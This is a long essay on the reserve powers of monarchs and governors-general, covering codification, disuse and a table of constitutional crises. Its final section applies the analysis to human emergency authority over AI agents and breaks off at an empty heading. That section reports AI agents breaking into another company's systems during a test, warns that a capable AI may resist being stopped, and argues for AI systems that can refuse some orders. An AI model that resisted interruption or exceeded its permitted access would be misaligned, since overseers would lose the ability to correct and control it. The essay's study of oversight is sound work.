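A rival commander could still undermine soldiers' obedience to the king. Mussolini had a militia and Antonescu had German allies, but neither man could give orders once he was under arrest. Tejero was free and had a commander of his own, and he held out for nearly 11 hours after the king's address. In Italy in September 1943, German commanders gave clear orders while the king and Badoglio gave almost none. In Romania after 1945, the Soviet Union controlled the decisive forces.

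Juan Carlos had another advantage that a governor-general facing a coup can seldom count on. The plotters had recruited officers by claiming to act for him, so he could do them great damage by denying it, and they had left his telephones working. The next group intended to avoid that mistake. According to infoLibre, the handwritten papers include a plan for another coup around the October 1982 election that listed the king's palace as a target.

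## Should reserve powers be written down?

Codifying a reserve power means writing down, in a constitution, a statute or an official manual, when and how a monarch or governor-general may use it. Spain's constitution gave Juan Carlos "supreme command" of the armed forces but did not explain what he could do with it. Countries have tried codification in very different ways, and some powers are much easier to write down than others. Written rules for choosing a prime minister can work well, but Australians have never agreed on a rule for dismissing a government whose budget the upper house is blocking.

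### From convention to constitutional text

Australia relies mostly on unwritten convention. Twomey gives an example from Western Australia in 1971. The Labor premier, John Tonkin, lost his majority when the Speaker died, and he asked the governor to prorogue parliament until after the by-election. The governor believed he could refuse, but he agreed because voters had elected the parliament only recently and the seat was safe, so the loss of the majority looked temporary. No legal text required him to consider either point.

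New Zealand describes its conventions in the Cabinet Manual. The manual is not law, and a cabinet can revise it, but each new government endorses it. Under the manual, the parties work out who can govern and announce the result, while the governor-general stays out of the talks. In 2017 the governing National Party won 56 seats and Labour won 46. New Zealand First held the balance of power, negotiated with both for nearly four weeks and chose Labour. National accepted this, and the governor-general appointed Labour's Jacinda Ardern without having to choose between the two parties.

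Papua New Guinea put detailed rules in its constitution. The governor-general must act on advice, parliament elects the prime minister, and a motion of no confidence normally has to name the replacement. This leaves the governor-general almost nothing to decide unless people disagree about who the ministers are, as they did in 2011. Detailed rules can also limit a governor-general later. In Solomon Islands, judges refused to add the power to summon parliament to the governor-general's long list of discretionary powers.

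Sweden transferred the monarch's role in choosing a prime minister to the Speaker of its parliament, the Riksdag. The parties agreed in 1971 to keep the monarchy without its political powers, and the Instrument of Government of 1974 carried this out. The Speaker consults the party leaders and proposes a candidate, who takes office unless more than half of the Riksdag's 349 members vote against. If the Riksdag rejects four candidates, an election follows.

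The election of September 2018 tested this procedure. The Riksdag rejected the Speaker's first two proposals, then accepted the Social Democrat Stefan Löfven in January 2019 with 115 votes for and 153 against, because rejecting him would have taken 175 votes. The process took more than four months, but the king had no part in it, and the rules set out what would happen if it failed.

A Speaker is usually a party politician, but this doesn't seem a serious drawback because he can do little alone. Even if he proposes a friend as prime minister, the Riksdag decides whether to accept the nominee. Luxembourg's 2009 amendment similarly left the decision on new laws to parliament alone.

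### Britain's fixed terms

Britain replaced a reserve power with a statute and then reversed the change. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 helped hold together a new coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, because the Conservative prime minister could no longer call an election whenever it suited his party. The Act set elections five years apart unless two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons (434 of 650) voted for an early one, or the House passed a no-confidence motion in set words and no government won a confidence vote within 14 days.

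The coalition lasted its full term. In 2017 Theresa May easily got two-thirds of the House to support an early election. But in 2019 Boris Johnson had lost his majority, the House would not pass his Brexit policy, and he failed three times to get an election. On the third attempt he won the vote by 299 to 70 but fell 135 short of the two-thirds threshold. Parliament then passed a separate act, by an ordinary majority, to hold an election that December.

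In *Oral evidence* (2021) to the Joint Committee on the Fixed-term Parliaments Act, Twomey calls the act "abominably badly drafted". It did not specify what a prime minister had to do in the 14 days after losing a no-confidence vote, and it let the government prorogue Parliament during that time. She had warned a parliamentary committee of this before the act passed. She also thinks May and Johnson used the act as a "fig leaf". They lost votes that would once have counted as a loss of confidence, but stayed in office as if only the act's no-confidence motion mattered.

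The Canadian political scientist Philippe Lagassé told the same committee that the act had changed the relationship between the government and the House. A prime minister could no longer threaten members with an election if they rejected an important bill, and a defeated government that could not call an election had more reason to carry on. Twomey answers that a government that ignores a convention for its own advantage has broken the convention, not changed it. Lagassé better explains why ministers ignored the convention, though Twomey is right that they should have followed it.

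Britain's experience is fairly weak evidence against fixed terms in general. New South Wales has had them for decades. Twomey, who once worked on that legislation for the state government, points out that changing it takes a referendum, whereas Britain could bypass its act by passing another. Brexit had also divided Johnson's party, which no electoral law could have prevented. But the drafting mistakes still count against codification, because Parliament passed the act after an expert had warned it about them.

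### What did Britain revive in 2022?

The *Dissolution and Calling of Parliament Act 2022* (2022) reversed the change in four steps.

Section 1 repeals the 2011 act. Section 2 makes the monarch's old powers to dissolve and call parliaments usable again, "as if the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011 had never been enacted". These were prerogative powers, which came from the common law and not from a statute. Repealing a statute does not normally bring back what it replaced, so Parliament had to state this intention expressly.

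Some lawyers doubted that a statute could restore a prerogative, since any power it created would be statutory. The Cambridge lawyer Mark Elliott argues in *Repealing the Fixed-term Parliaments Act* (Public Law for Everyone, 2020) that the prerogative had never gone away. Under the 2011 act, Parliament could not "otherwise be dissolved", which stopped anyone using the prerogative but did not abolish it. This seems the more natural reading. The disagreement would matter mainly if a court had to review a dissolution, which section 3 of the 2022 act is meant to prevent.

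Section 3 bars courts from questioning the use or "purported" use of these powers, any decision or purported decision about them, or their "limits or extent". The minister responsible, Smith (2021), explained the wording in a letter to a parliamentary committee. "Purported" is there because of *Anisminic*, a 1968 case in which Britain's highest court held that a decision based on a legal error was not really a decision, so a clause protecting decisions did not cover it. "Limits or extent" responds to the 2019 prorogation ruling, which depended on the limits of a power. Courts can still review prorogation because it is outside section 3.

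Two former Supreme Court judges, Lady Hale and Lord Sumption, feared that under the draft bill a government could dissolve Parliament without an election following, and that no court could intervene. Ministers fixed this by making every dissolution start the election timetable automatically. They did not set a deadline for the new Parliament to meet, arguing that any government would want to begin its legislative programme. That assumption is too trusting, since a prime minister who had just lost an election would have good reason to delay. A shortage of money would eventually force the government to recall Parliament, but perhaps only after months.

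Section 4 dissolves Parliament automatically five years after it first meets. *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2022), the official explanatory notes, describes this as broadly a return to the position before 2011.

The act does not specify whether the monarch may refuse a dissolution. The government's draft principles said that the prime minister would "advise" one, which implied that the monarch had to agree. The parliamentary committee reviewing the bill objected. UK ministers then accepted, in the *Government response to the Joint Committee on the Fixed-term Parliament Act Report* (2021), that a prime minister only "requests" a dissolution and that the monarch may refuse in exceptional circumstances. Smith called the monarch "the constitutional backstop".

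So the power to refuse returned, but the conditions for using it are still unwritten. The committee suggested one case in which the monarch might refuse, when a prime minister loses an election and asks for another before anyone else can form a government. The Lascelles Principles are also relevant again. None of this has been tested, because Charles III granted Rishi Sunak's request in May 2024, when Parliament was near the end of its term.

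In February 2022 the House of Lords voted by 200 to 160 to keep a written check by requiring the Commons to approve any early dissolution, but the Commons rejected the change by 292 to 217. Most of the reviewing committee had also opposed a Commons vote, because it could leave a government unable either to govern or to hold an election. But the two-thirds threshold caused much of the trouble in 2019. Johnson's 299 votes to 70 would have been enough under a simple majority, though some members who abstained might then have voted against him. A simple majority vote would have been better than relying on the king, who would be very reluctant to refuse a dissolution.

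### The case for written rules

Evatt made the classic argument for codification in 1936, after the dismissal of Lang. He thought a governor and his ministers should both know in advance what the governor could do, and he wanted the rules defined and made law. If the rules are vague, a prime minister can honestly believe he is safe while a governor-general just as honestly believes he has a duty to dismiss him, roughly as Whitlam and Kerr did in 1975.

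Written rules also give politicians time to change course. A prime minister who knows he will lose office on a certain date unless he wins a vote can negotiate, resign or call an election before then. A governor-general who follows a published rule is harder to accuse of taking sides and has less need to ask judges for secret advice.

Written rules can also leave the most political judgement to parliament. Twomey suggested to the British committee that, in a motion of no confidence, the House should either say that it has confidence in nobody and ask for an election on a stated date, or name the person who should govern instead. The monarch would then only carry out the House's decision. If Canada had had such a rule in 1926, Lord Byng would not have had to guess whether Meighen could govern.

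However, Twomey does not want the monarch to become a formality. She told the committee that a queen with no real constitutional role would be a "tourist attraction", which people might one day replace with a cheaper one. Sweden is a good counterexample, since its monarchy has lasted half a century without these powers. Twomey may still be right about Australia, where she thinks the governor-general's role in protecting the constitution has kept the country from becoming a republic.

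### The case against

Eugene Forsey thought no drafter could foresee every crisis. He warned that putting the conventions into an ordinary law would ossify them, and that "to embody them in a Constitution is to petrify them". In Western Australia, for example, a seemingly sensible rule that no premier without a majority may suspend parliament would have put Tonkin's government at risk because one member had died.

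A better rule can sometimes solve the problem. Several Australian states with fixed terms give a government eight days after losing a confidence vote to win back the House before the governor acts. This protects a government that loses by accident, perhaps because some members went home early, but still removes one that has lost its majority. But drafters can only write rules for problems they foresee, and Belgium's in 1831 did not foresee a healthy king refusing to sign one law.

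Politicians can also exploit a written rule, as Telavi did with Tuvalu's rule on yearly sittings of parliament. A convention is harder to exploit because it has a purpose as well as a wording. Twomey would have governors-general start from principles, such as a government's duty to answer to parliament, rather than from a fixed list of reserve powers. That is sound advice for a fair-minded governor-general, but it gives little protection against a biased one.

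The third objection is that written rules bring in the courts. Sir Harry Gibbs, a former chief justice of Australia, thought that under any plan for an Australian president, the president might ignore the conventions if judges could not enforce them, but that the delay and uncertainty of enforcement might do great damage in a crisis. The courts in Solomon Islands took about five weeks in 2026, which was tolerable there but would have been too slow in Australia once the money had run out.

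In *Pathway to a Republic (part 2)*, another former chief justice, Brennan (2011), proposed a way round this. A president who wanted to use a reserve power would first ask a council of three former governors-general, presidents or senior judges. The council would decide whether the president had reasonable grounds to think the step "absolutely necessary" for the rule of law or for responsible government. No court could review the step if the council found such grounds, but a court could if the council found none and the president went ahead anyway.

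Kerr would have consulted such a council instead of talking privately with Barwick, and it might well have told him to wait. But it would still have needed to know whether a government that has the House's confidence and lacks supply must leave office.

### Australia's attempts to draft the rules

Australians have repeatedly tried to write these rules down since 1975. In 1983 and 1985, constitutional conventions attended by federal and state politicians adopted lists of practices for everyone to follow, but the lists had no legal force. The Republic Advisory Committee, which the federal government set up in 1993, offered options ranging from a short clause keeping the existing conventions to a full code stating when a head of state could act without advice.

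A further convention in 1998 chose something close to the short clause, and the government put it into the republic bill that voters rejected in 1999. The Referendum Taskforce (1999), the officials who prepared the referendum, set out the proposed section 59. The president would have to follow ministers' advice, but could use a reserve power "in accordance with the constitutional conventions relating to the exercise of that power". Another clause allowed the conventions to keep evolving. The taskforce left open whether courts could enforce them.

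Brennan tested this clause against the dismissal of 1975. Kerr relied on a convention that a prime minister who cannot obtain supply must resign or call an election. The constitutional lawyer George Winterton thought dismissal was proper only if the prime minister had lost the confidence of the House. Both could have cited section 59, because it required the president to follow the convention without defining it. The clause on evolution added to the ambiguity, since Kerr's supporters could argue that Australia had developed its own rule to suit its powerful Senate.

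A clearer clause would have had to choose. These three versions are illustrations, not official drafts.

| The president may dismiss a prime minister who... | Effect in 1975 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| has lost the confidence of the House | Whitlam stays in office | A government could run out of money and refuse to leave |
| cannot obtain supply | Kerr can act once the Senate blocks the budget | Any opposition with control of the Senate could force an election |
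| cannot obtain supply and has run out of money | Kerr must wait until about the end of November | Public servants might go unpaid if the change of government went wrong |

The third version seems the fairest while the Senate keeps its power over the budget. It gives both sides time to compromise and still offers a way out if they don't. But Labor would find it hard to accept because it would let the Senate bring down a government by waiting, and Kerr's defenders would resist the implication that he acted too early. A constitutional amendment needs a national majority and majorities in at least four of the six states, so either side could probably defeat a clause it saw as a judgment on the 1975 dismissal.

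Australians would do better to decide first whether the Senate should be able to block a budget. If the Senate couldn't, a government with the House's confidence could always get its money, and the first version would be enough.

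## Does a power stay usable if it is almost never used?

Even a well-drafted reserve power may be needed only once in a lifetime. A power can lose its force through long disuse even though its text stays in place, which lawyers call desuetude. No British monarch has refused assent to a bill for more than three centuries, and hardly anyone thinks one still could. But Kerr's letter dismissing Whitlam took effect at once, even though 43 years had passed since the dismissal of Lang.

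### Three ways to lose a power

*Original Powers* (Dalwood, 2024) summarises and disputes the constitutional scholar Richard Albert's account of desuetude. Albert holds that a constitutional power lapses, though the text of the constitution stays the same, when three conditions are met: the power has gone unused for a significant time, politicians knew about it and chose not to use it, and they publicly repudiated it. People then come to expect that nobody will use the power, this expectation becomes a convention, and breaking it becomes politically intolerable.

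Through disuse, a holder can lose legal validity (whether a court would uphold the act), legitimacy (whether other politicians and officials would accept that the holder had the right to act), and practical ability (whether the people needed to carry out the act would do so). Albert's theory is mainly about legitimacy. A power can remain legally valid after it loses legitimacy, because courts usually ask only whether anyone has repealed the text. Practical ability can disappear separately, as it did for King Michael of Romania, who still had his formal powers in 1947 but no soldiers to enforce them.

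### Canada's power to disallow provincial laws

Canada's 1867 constitution lets the federal government disallow, or annul, a provincial law within a year of receiving a copy. The governor-general does this on the cabinet's advice, so it is not strictly a reserve power, but few powers have fallen out of use so visibly. According to figures Dalwood takes from Albert, Ottawa disallowed 65 provincial laws between 1867 and 1896, 31 between 1896 and 1920, and 16 between 1920 and 1943. The last was an Alberta law that restricted land deals with "enemy aliens" and Hutterites, a Protestant group.

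In 1938, after Ottawa had disallowed three Alberta laws, the Supreme Court of Canada advised unanimously that the federal power to disallow provincial laws was still valid. One judge saw "no room for serious argument", since nobody had repealed it. In 1981 a majority of the same court said the power was still open in law but had fallen into disuse "to all intents and purposes". The power remains legally valid, but its use is no longer seen as legitimate. Ahmed, Albert and Perry, in *Enforcing Constitutional Conventions*, report a broad consensus today that a convention forbids it.

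Disuse alone does not explain this, because the disallowance power was already declining while governments still used it. Governments stopped using it partly because they had found a better way to deal with provincial laws they objected to. The Canadian scholar Peter Hogg, whom Dalwood quotes, thought that democratic responsibility and judicial review had left no room for the power, since a province's voters can deal with an unwise law and a court can deal with an unconstitutional one. When Alberta defined marriage in 2000 as between a man and a woman, the federal government asked the Supreme Court about marriage instead of disallowing the law.

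Dalwood replies that politicians never repudiated the power of disallowance. A package of constitutional changes agreed in 1971 would have abolished it, but Quebec rejected the package. In the 1981 negotiations, the provinces won a clause that lets them override some constitutional rights, and the federal government no longer offered to give up disallowance. Dalwood concludes that both sides knowingly kept the power as a check on the provinces, and that the federal government could use it against provincial laws restricting the rights of transgender people.

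Her history is a real problem for Albert's third condition, since politicians don't normally bargain over a power they have repudiated. But keeping a power in the text is much weaker evidence of its legitimacy than using it. No federal government has disallowed a law since, even though provinces have used the override clause that disallowance was supposedly meant to check.

A power that loses legitimacy could also lose legal force, without a constitutional amendment, if courts accepted an argument by Ahmed and colleagues. They argue that courts should enforce conventions that move a power from its legal holder to the person whom politicians accept as its proper user. Under their proposal, if Ottawa disallowed a law, a court would first declare that it had broken the convention, and would strike down the disallowance only if a declaration was not enough. They acknowledge that this would extend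 existing law.

### The royal veto

The royal veto, last used by Queen Anne in 1708 (1707 by the old calendar), is the standard example of a power that lapsed through disuse. James Bowden argues on Parliamentum that the veto no longer exists, because it belonged to a time when ministers depended on the monarch's favour. Even George III never used it. The Victorian writer Walter Bagehot thought the queen would have to sign "her own death-warrant" if both houses of Parliament sent it to her.

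By Bowden's dating, the veto had gone unused for about 130 years before governments came to depend firmly on the Commons, so the modern democratic reason for not using it came after the disuse began. Hogg knew of no monarch or governor-general who had ever explicitly acknowledged a duty to assent. Ministers were the ones who repudiated the veto, as when the Canadian cabinet called it "obsolete and practically non-existent" in 1882. Bowden adds that the royal website has since said the monarch is required to assent.

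The veto still exists, at least as a matter of law, so Bowden goes too far in saying that it does not. Ahmed and colleagues still list it among the monarch's legal powers, and Canada's constitution expressly lets the governor-general withhold assent. The veto is also unusually easy to carry out, because the monarch only has to leave a bill unsigned, whereas a dismissed prime minister has to leave and somebody has to replace him. So the monarch probably still has a legally valid veto and much of the practical ability to use it, but has almost no legitimacy in doing so.

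A power that is almost never used is hard to write into a constitution. In the record of the Oireachtas (1922), Ireland's parliament, a member complains that if the constitution has to include the law on the Crown's veto, it should also say that the law is dead. "Either the veto is dead or alive," he said, and if it was alive, members should know how far. He mentioned that the Crown had recently withheld assent from two Queensland bills because they seemed confiscatory. London had to agree to them in the end, which supported his case, but the delay showed that the veto still had some force in Queensland.

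The convention that the monarch assents to bills may also be narrower than three centuries of practice suggest. Twomey cites several constitutional writers who have discussed whether a monarch could refuse a bill that would subvert democracy. The thousands of ordinary bills monarchs have signed are little evidence of whether they would have to sign a bill like that.

### Why 43 years was not too long

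The length of time a power goes unused does not by itself determine whether it stays usable. Canada's Supreme Court wrote in 1981 that the federal power to disallow provincial laws had fallen into disuse, 38 years after it was last used. In Australia, Kerr dismissed Whitlam in 1975, 43 years after Game dismissed Lang.

The comparison is a little unfair, because Victoria's governor forced a premier to resign in 1945, during those 43 years. But Game and the Victorian governor were state governors. No governor-general had dismissed a federal government since federation in 1901, so at the federal level Kerr used a power that had gone unused for 74 years.

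The number of occasions for using a power matters more than the number of years. Suppose a situation justifying dismissal arises at random about once in 40 years. Even a holder who was always willing to act would have about a one-in-three chance of going 43 years without a dismissal (e^(−43/40) ≈ 0.34). By contrast, a parliament that passes only 20 bills a year gives the monarch 6,000 chances to refuse assent in three centuries. These numbers are only illustrative, and a monarch may have wanted to refuse very few of those bills. But Albert is right to require conscious disuse, since a power can go unused for decades simply because no occasion for it arises.

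Australians had not repudiated the power either. Even Evatt wanted rules for its use, not its abolition.

### Deterrence or decay?

A power may also go unused because it deters, as Charteris suggested to Kerr in 1975. A prime minister who expects the governor-general to dismiss him for staying on after losing a confidence vote will resign first.

A reserve power that still deters politicians can look the same from outside as one that has decayed. *Conventions in Court* (Vermeule, 2013) distinguishes politicians who follow a convention because they fear the consequences of breaking it from those who think they ought to follow it. Some have absorbed the rule so completely that breaking it never occurs to them. An observer can hardly tell these groups apart, because those who act from fear will often claim to act on principle. A prime minister who resigns after losing a vote could belong to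 any of them, and the resignation is evidence of deterrence only if fear prompted it.

Private records are the best evidence of whether a rarely used power still works. Twomey reports that Malcolm Turnbull, Australia's prime minister from 2015 to 2018, revealed in his memoirs that the governor-general had warned him not to expect a prorogation while his government was temporarily in a minority. If the warning made Turnbull give up a prorogation he wanted, the power to refuse one worked without being used. According to Twomey's *Parliament, the Executive and ViceRegal Reserve Powers*, Canada's governor-general Adrienne Clarkson decided in 2004 that she would not allow an election within six months of the last one, but this could have deterred the prime minister only if he knew about it.

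A clear occasion to use a power also helps show whether it has decayed or has only been deterring people. If it has decayed, the holder will hesitate or other people will ignore the order; otherwise, the holder will act and be obeyed. Another test is to compare a country before and after it abolishes a power. If Sweden's king had been restraining ministers, their conduct should have worsened after 1974. Any such effect is hard to measure because parliament, courts and voters also restrain ministers.

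The 1975 dismissal shows that a reserve power can fail to deter even while it is still usable. Harry Evans, then a young Senate officer, bet a colleague that Kerr would not dismiss Whitlam, because he thought the risk of failing to get the budget passed was too high. Whitlam seems to have been just as confident, so the power did not restrain him, but Kerr was still able to use it to remove him. This is probably the worst combination, because the country gets the crisis without the restraint that might have prevented it.

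### What famous crises leave out

Famous crises are a biased sample for judging whether a rarely used power stays usable, because a governor-general's quiet warning can change a prime minister's mind before a crisis develops. In 1987, for example, Queensland's governor warned the premier, Sir Joh Bjelke-Petersen, who had lost his party's support, that if he resigned to form a new ministry, he might not be reappointed. Leaving out such warnings makes reserve powers look more disruptive and less useful than they are.

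Historians also overlook quiet failures. In 1911 the lieutenant-governor of New South Wales refused to prorogue parliament for a Labor government that had lost its majority when two members resigned. The acting leader, William Holman, then resigned, calculating that the opposition could not govern. He was right, and the lieutenant-governor had to reinstate him and grant the prorogation. There may be even less evidence of cases where someone should have used a reserve power but did nothing.

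The table covers the main occasions since 1920 on which a holder acted, or refused to act, without ministers' advice or against it.

| Case | Trigger | Warning | Who had to obey | Who decided afterwards | What happened to the office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 1920 | King thought voters had turned against the government | Calls for an election, but no threat of dismissal | Ministers and a new cabinet | Party leaders, then voters | No king has tried it since |
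| Italy, 1922 | Ministers wanted a state of siege against the fascists | None | The cabinet | Mussolini, once in office | Survived until 1946 |
| Canada, 1926 | Prime minister wanted an election before a censure vote | Not needed for a refusal | King, while the House had to support Meighen | The House, then voters | No federal refusal of an election since |
| New South Wales, 1932 | Ministers told officials to defy federal law | Written demand with a deadline | Lang and his officials | Voters, within a month | Unchanged |
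| South Africa, 1939 | Prime minister lost the vote on war and wanted an election | Not needed for a refusal | Hertzog | Parliament, which had just voted | Unchanged |
| Italy, 1943 | Mussolini's own party council voted against him | None | A few carabinieri | No elected body at the time | Voters abolished it in 1946 |
| Romania, 1944 | Antonescu refused an armistice | A last request at the palace | Palace guards, then the army | Soviet occupiers | King abdicated in 1947 |
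| Australia, 1975 | Senate blocked the budget | None | Whitlam, while the Senate had to pass the budget | Voters, 32 days after the dissolution | Voters kept it in 1999 |
| Spain, 1981 | Armed men seized parliament | Orders by telephone, telex and television | Regional commanders | The freed parliament | Survived |
| Grenada, 1983 | Soldiers killed the prime minister | None | Local officials, with foreign troops in control | Voters, 14 months later | Survived |
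| Fiji, 1987 | Soldiers arrested the government | Order to return to lawful allegiance | Soldiers, who ignored it | Rabuka, by a second coup | Ended with the republic |
| Belgium, 1990 | King objected to an abortion law | Letter to the prime minister | Nobody, as ministers signed instead | Both chambers | Kept its powers on paper |
| Luxembourg, 2008 | Grand Duke objected to a euthanasia law | Objection before the final vote | Nobody, as parliament changed the rule | Parliament | Lost the power to approve laws |
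| Papua New Guinea, 2011 | Two groups claimed to be the cabinet | None | Parliament, police and officials | A newly elected parliament | Parliament suspended the holder for five days |
| Tuvalu, 2013 | Prime minister avoided a confidence vote | Summons to parliament | Telavi | Parliament, within days | Survived |
| British Columbia, 2017 | Premier lost a confidence vote and wanted an election | Not needed for a refusal | Clark | The legislature, which had just voted | Unchanged |

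### Where the power worked

In the clearest successes (South Africa, Tuvalu and British Columbia), the holder of the power did not have to guess what the public wanted, because parliament had just voted or the prime minister was openly preventing a vote. Somebody was ready to take over, and an elected chamber could quickly confirm or reverse the result. The holder also needed very few people to obey. New South Wales fits most of this pattern, although Lang still had his majority.

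Other cases don't fit this pattern well. Kerr gave no warning and acted against the majority in the House, yet his decision held. Victor Emmanuel had Mussolini arrested without the approval of any elected body, and Michael needed a whole army to fight for him, but both kings succeeded. Victor Emmanuel's refusal to sign the martial law decree in 1922 also took effect, and it helped bring in a dictatorship. In Papua New Guinea the governor-general failed even though the highest court was on his side, and Christian X failed although he had judged the voters fairly well.

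The time since a power was last used does not separate the successes from the failures. Neither Juan Carlos, under a constitution barely two years old, nor Ganilau in Fiji had a precedent, but most of the Spanish commanders obeyed and the Fijian soldiers did not. These patterns are tentative because the cases are few and were chosen mostly for their drama. It is even harder to tell how intervening affected the office itself. The monarchy ended in Italy, Romania and Fiji within a few years after the monarch or governor-general intervened, but war, occupation or a coup contributed heavily in each country.

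## What do these cases suggest about emergency-only human authority over AI?

Monarchs and governors-general sign nearly everything ministers send them and keep a right to act alone in emergencies. People could end up in a similar position under emergency-only human authority, where AI systems normally act on their own and people keep only the right to stop or override them. For example, a company might let AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) order stock, pay suppliers and schedule deliveries, while a manager watches a summary and can halt everything.

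Emergency-only authority has an obvious appeal. People who use many automated systems at once have neither the time nor the capacity to control each one in detail, as Herrmann (2026) points out in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*. Competition also discourages routine human control. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that once machines are better at important work, putting a person in charge of it will look irresponsible.

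### Who compares people with monarchs?

In the same interview, Duvenaud asks how kings who once owned everything ended up in a "figurehead role" with little room to manoeuvre. He fears that people could likewise become the "useless head of state" of a machine economy they own but do not understand.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Governments treat citizens well partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight, and that need shrinks as AI takes over the work. Politicians might still pass the laws, but they could depend on AI systems to propose, draft and interpret them. Humans would "nominally maintain sovereignty" while AI systems did much of the governing.

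Duvenaud's comparison is about income and influence. Applying it to reserve powers and to a right to stop AI systems is an inference from the constitutional cases, as are the parallels with particular crises that follow.

The history of monarchy also fits Duvenaud's argument less neatly than he suggests. English kings became figureheads partly by force. Parliament's side executed Charles I in 1649, and James II lost his throne in the revolution of 1688. Most of the remaining powers passed quietly to ministers only after that. A sceptic can add that if AI systems reliably follow instructions, their owners can notice their own loss of influence and change the instructions. For this reason, the essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats gradual disempowerment mainly as a useful way to think about more familiar dangers, misaligned AI and concentrated power. Duvenaud replies that people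 can all see a bad outcome coming and still fail to coordinate against it, as happened before the First World War.

Handing work to AI does not by itself take power away from people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that people may keep effective decision rights, the option to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. An emergency right to stop the AI is an effective decision right only if its holder knows when to act, can act, will be obeyed and can bear the consequences.

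### Knowing when to act

The constitutional cases often came with a clear signal. Judith Guichon had a recorded vote against Christy Clark's government, and Sir Philip Game had a copy of Lang's circular. Someone supervising AI agents usually has far more material to review, and it is much less clear.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on why such supervision fails. Agents produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can read them. Many also ask for permission so often that users stop paying attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. Experienced programmers who supervise coding agents take shortcuts, such as assuming code is correct because it passes its tests.

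The skill of supervising also fades. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues think this applies to AI agents, and that people who rarely need to intervene lose the ability to do so. Their evidence, which includes studies of essay writing and programmers' own reports, is suggestive, but none of it directly tests whether someone with a rarely used emergency power would miss a dangerous failure. Still, people seem unlikely to get better at recognising failures by seeing less of the work.

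The company best placed to switch off an AI system may not know that it needs to, whereas a governor-general can hardly overlook a prime minister who refuses to leave office. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, about 700 AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only days later.

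### Being able to act

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that intervening takes both the understanding to recognise when action is needed and enough control to carry it out. Badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so, which creates an illusion of human control.

The European Union's AI Act tries to require both. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand their limits, override their outputs and interrupt them with a "stop" button or something similar. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the article does not apply yet, because the EU has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The paper also points out that many AI agents may not count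 as high-risk, and that the oversight rules are not well suited to systems designed to run largely without people.

Perez thinks laws like this one focus too much on the stop button. For a stop to work, people have to settle what can be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so and whose knowledge counts. He examined 40 laws and other governance documents and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven.

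He also had two language models classify about 1,400 reported cases of harm from AI. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 cases he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal authority in cases of economic and social harm, and technical means in cases involving physical harm or AI agents. A stop that works early enough may prevent the harm and so never enter the data, which means the 80 per cent figure is not a general failure rate for stop mechanisms. Histories of reserve powers have the same gap, since they tend to leave out the quiet warnings that worked.

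A right to stop something does not guarantee that anyone will use it, even when the danger is obvious. Perez describes how Steven McCluskey fell on an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the simple, well-marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use, and he died ten days later. This was unusual, because bystanders intervened in most of the public emergencies that researchers have studied on video, though those were conflicts between people.

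Stopping a system entirely can also be too crude. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Herrmann wants systems that allow smaller interventions. For instance, the driver of a self-parking car might pause it while some children pass, take the wheel briefly or make it turn earlier, and then let it continue. Reserve powers are also more useful with such intermediate steps. Michaëlle Jean could grant Stephen Harper a short prorogation, whereas a governor-general who can only dismiss a prime minister or do nothing has two bad options in many crises.

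### Being obeyed

OpenAI's directors had an undisputed legal right to dismiss the company's chief executive, but in 2023 they could not make a dismissal last. A non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and its duty was to the company's mission, not to its investors. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, learned of the decision shortly beforehand and soon offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to join him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. By the night of 21 November the company had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

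The closest constitutional parallel to the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman is Denmark in 1920, where Christian X also dismissed a leader, faced a threat by organised workers to stop work, and gave way within a week. In both cases, those who held the power had planned the dismissal much better than what would follow. The board also repeated Kerr's mistake of giving no warning. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of a law firm's review, the board had acted within its discretion but had not given Altman a chance to respond to its concerns. A warning might have settled the matter, and would at least have given employees a reason to take the board's side.

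The case is weaker evidence about dangerous AI, because the board dismissed a person and left the company's AI systems running. The same review found that the decision did not arise from concerns about safety. Employees saw their company collapsing over an unexplained quarrel, and they might have behaved quite differently if the directors had shown them a dangerous system. Still, the case shows that people whose cooperation a board needs can defeat it, particularly when their jobs and shares are at stake.

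A company could try to avoid this by building the stop into the machine, so that no employee has to agree to it. A working switch would be more reliable than Spain's regional commanders in 1981, several of whom spent the evening deciding whether to obey the king. But Perez warns that a sufficiently capable AI system may resist interruption, so making it obey is an unsolved engineering problem.

There is also a case for AI systems that can refuse some orders. Kulveit and colleagues see soldiers' and police officers' ability to refuse as a protection against governments that turn on their citizens. Duvenaud makes the same point about coups, whose leaders now have to win over many commanders and soldiers but would not need to if they controlled an army of robots. A perfectly obedient AI system would therefore give the person who controlled it more power than Juan Carlos or Victor Emmanuel ever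 had, and it would matter much more who that person was.

### Bearing the cost

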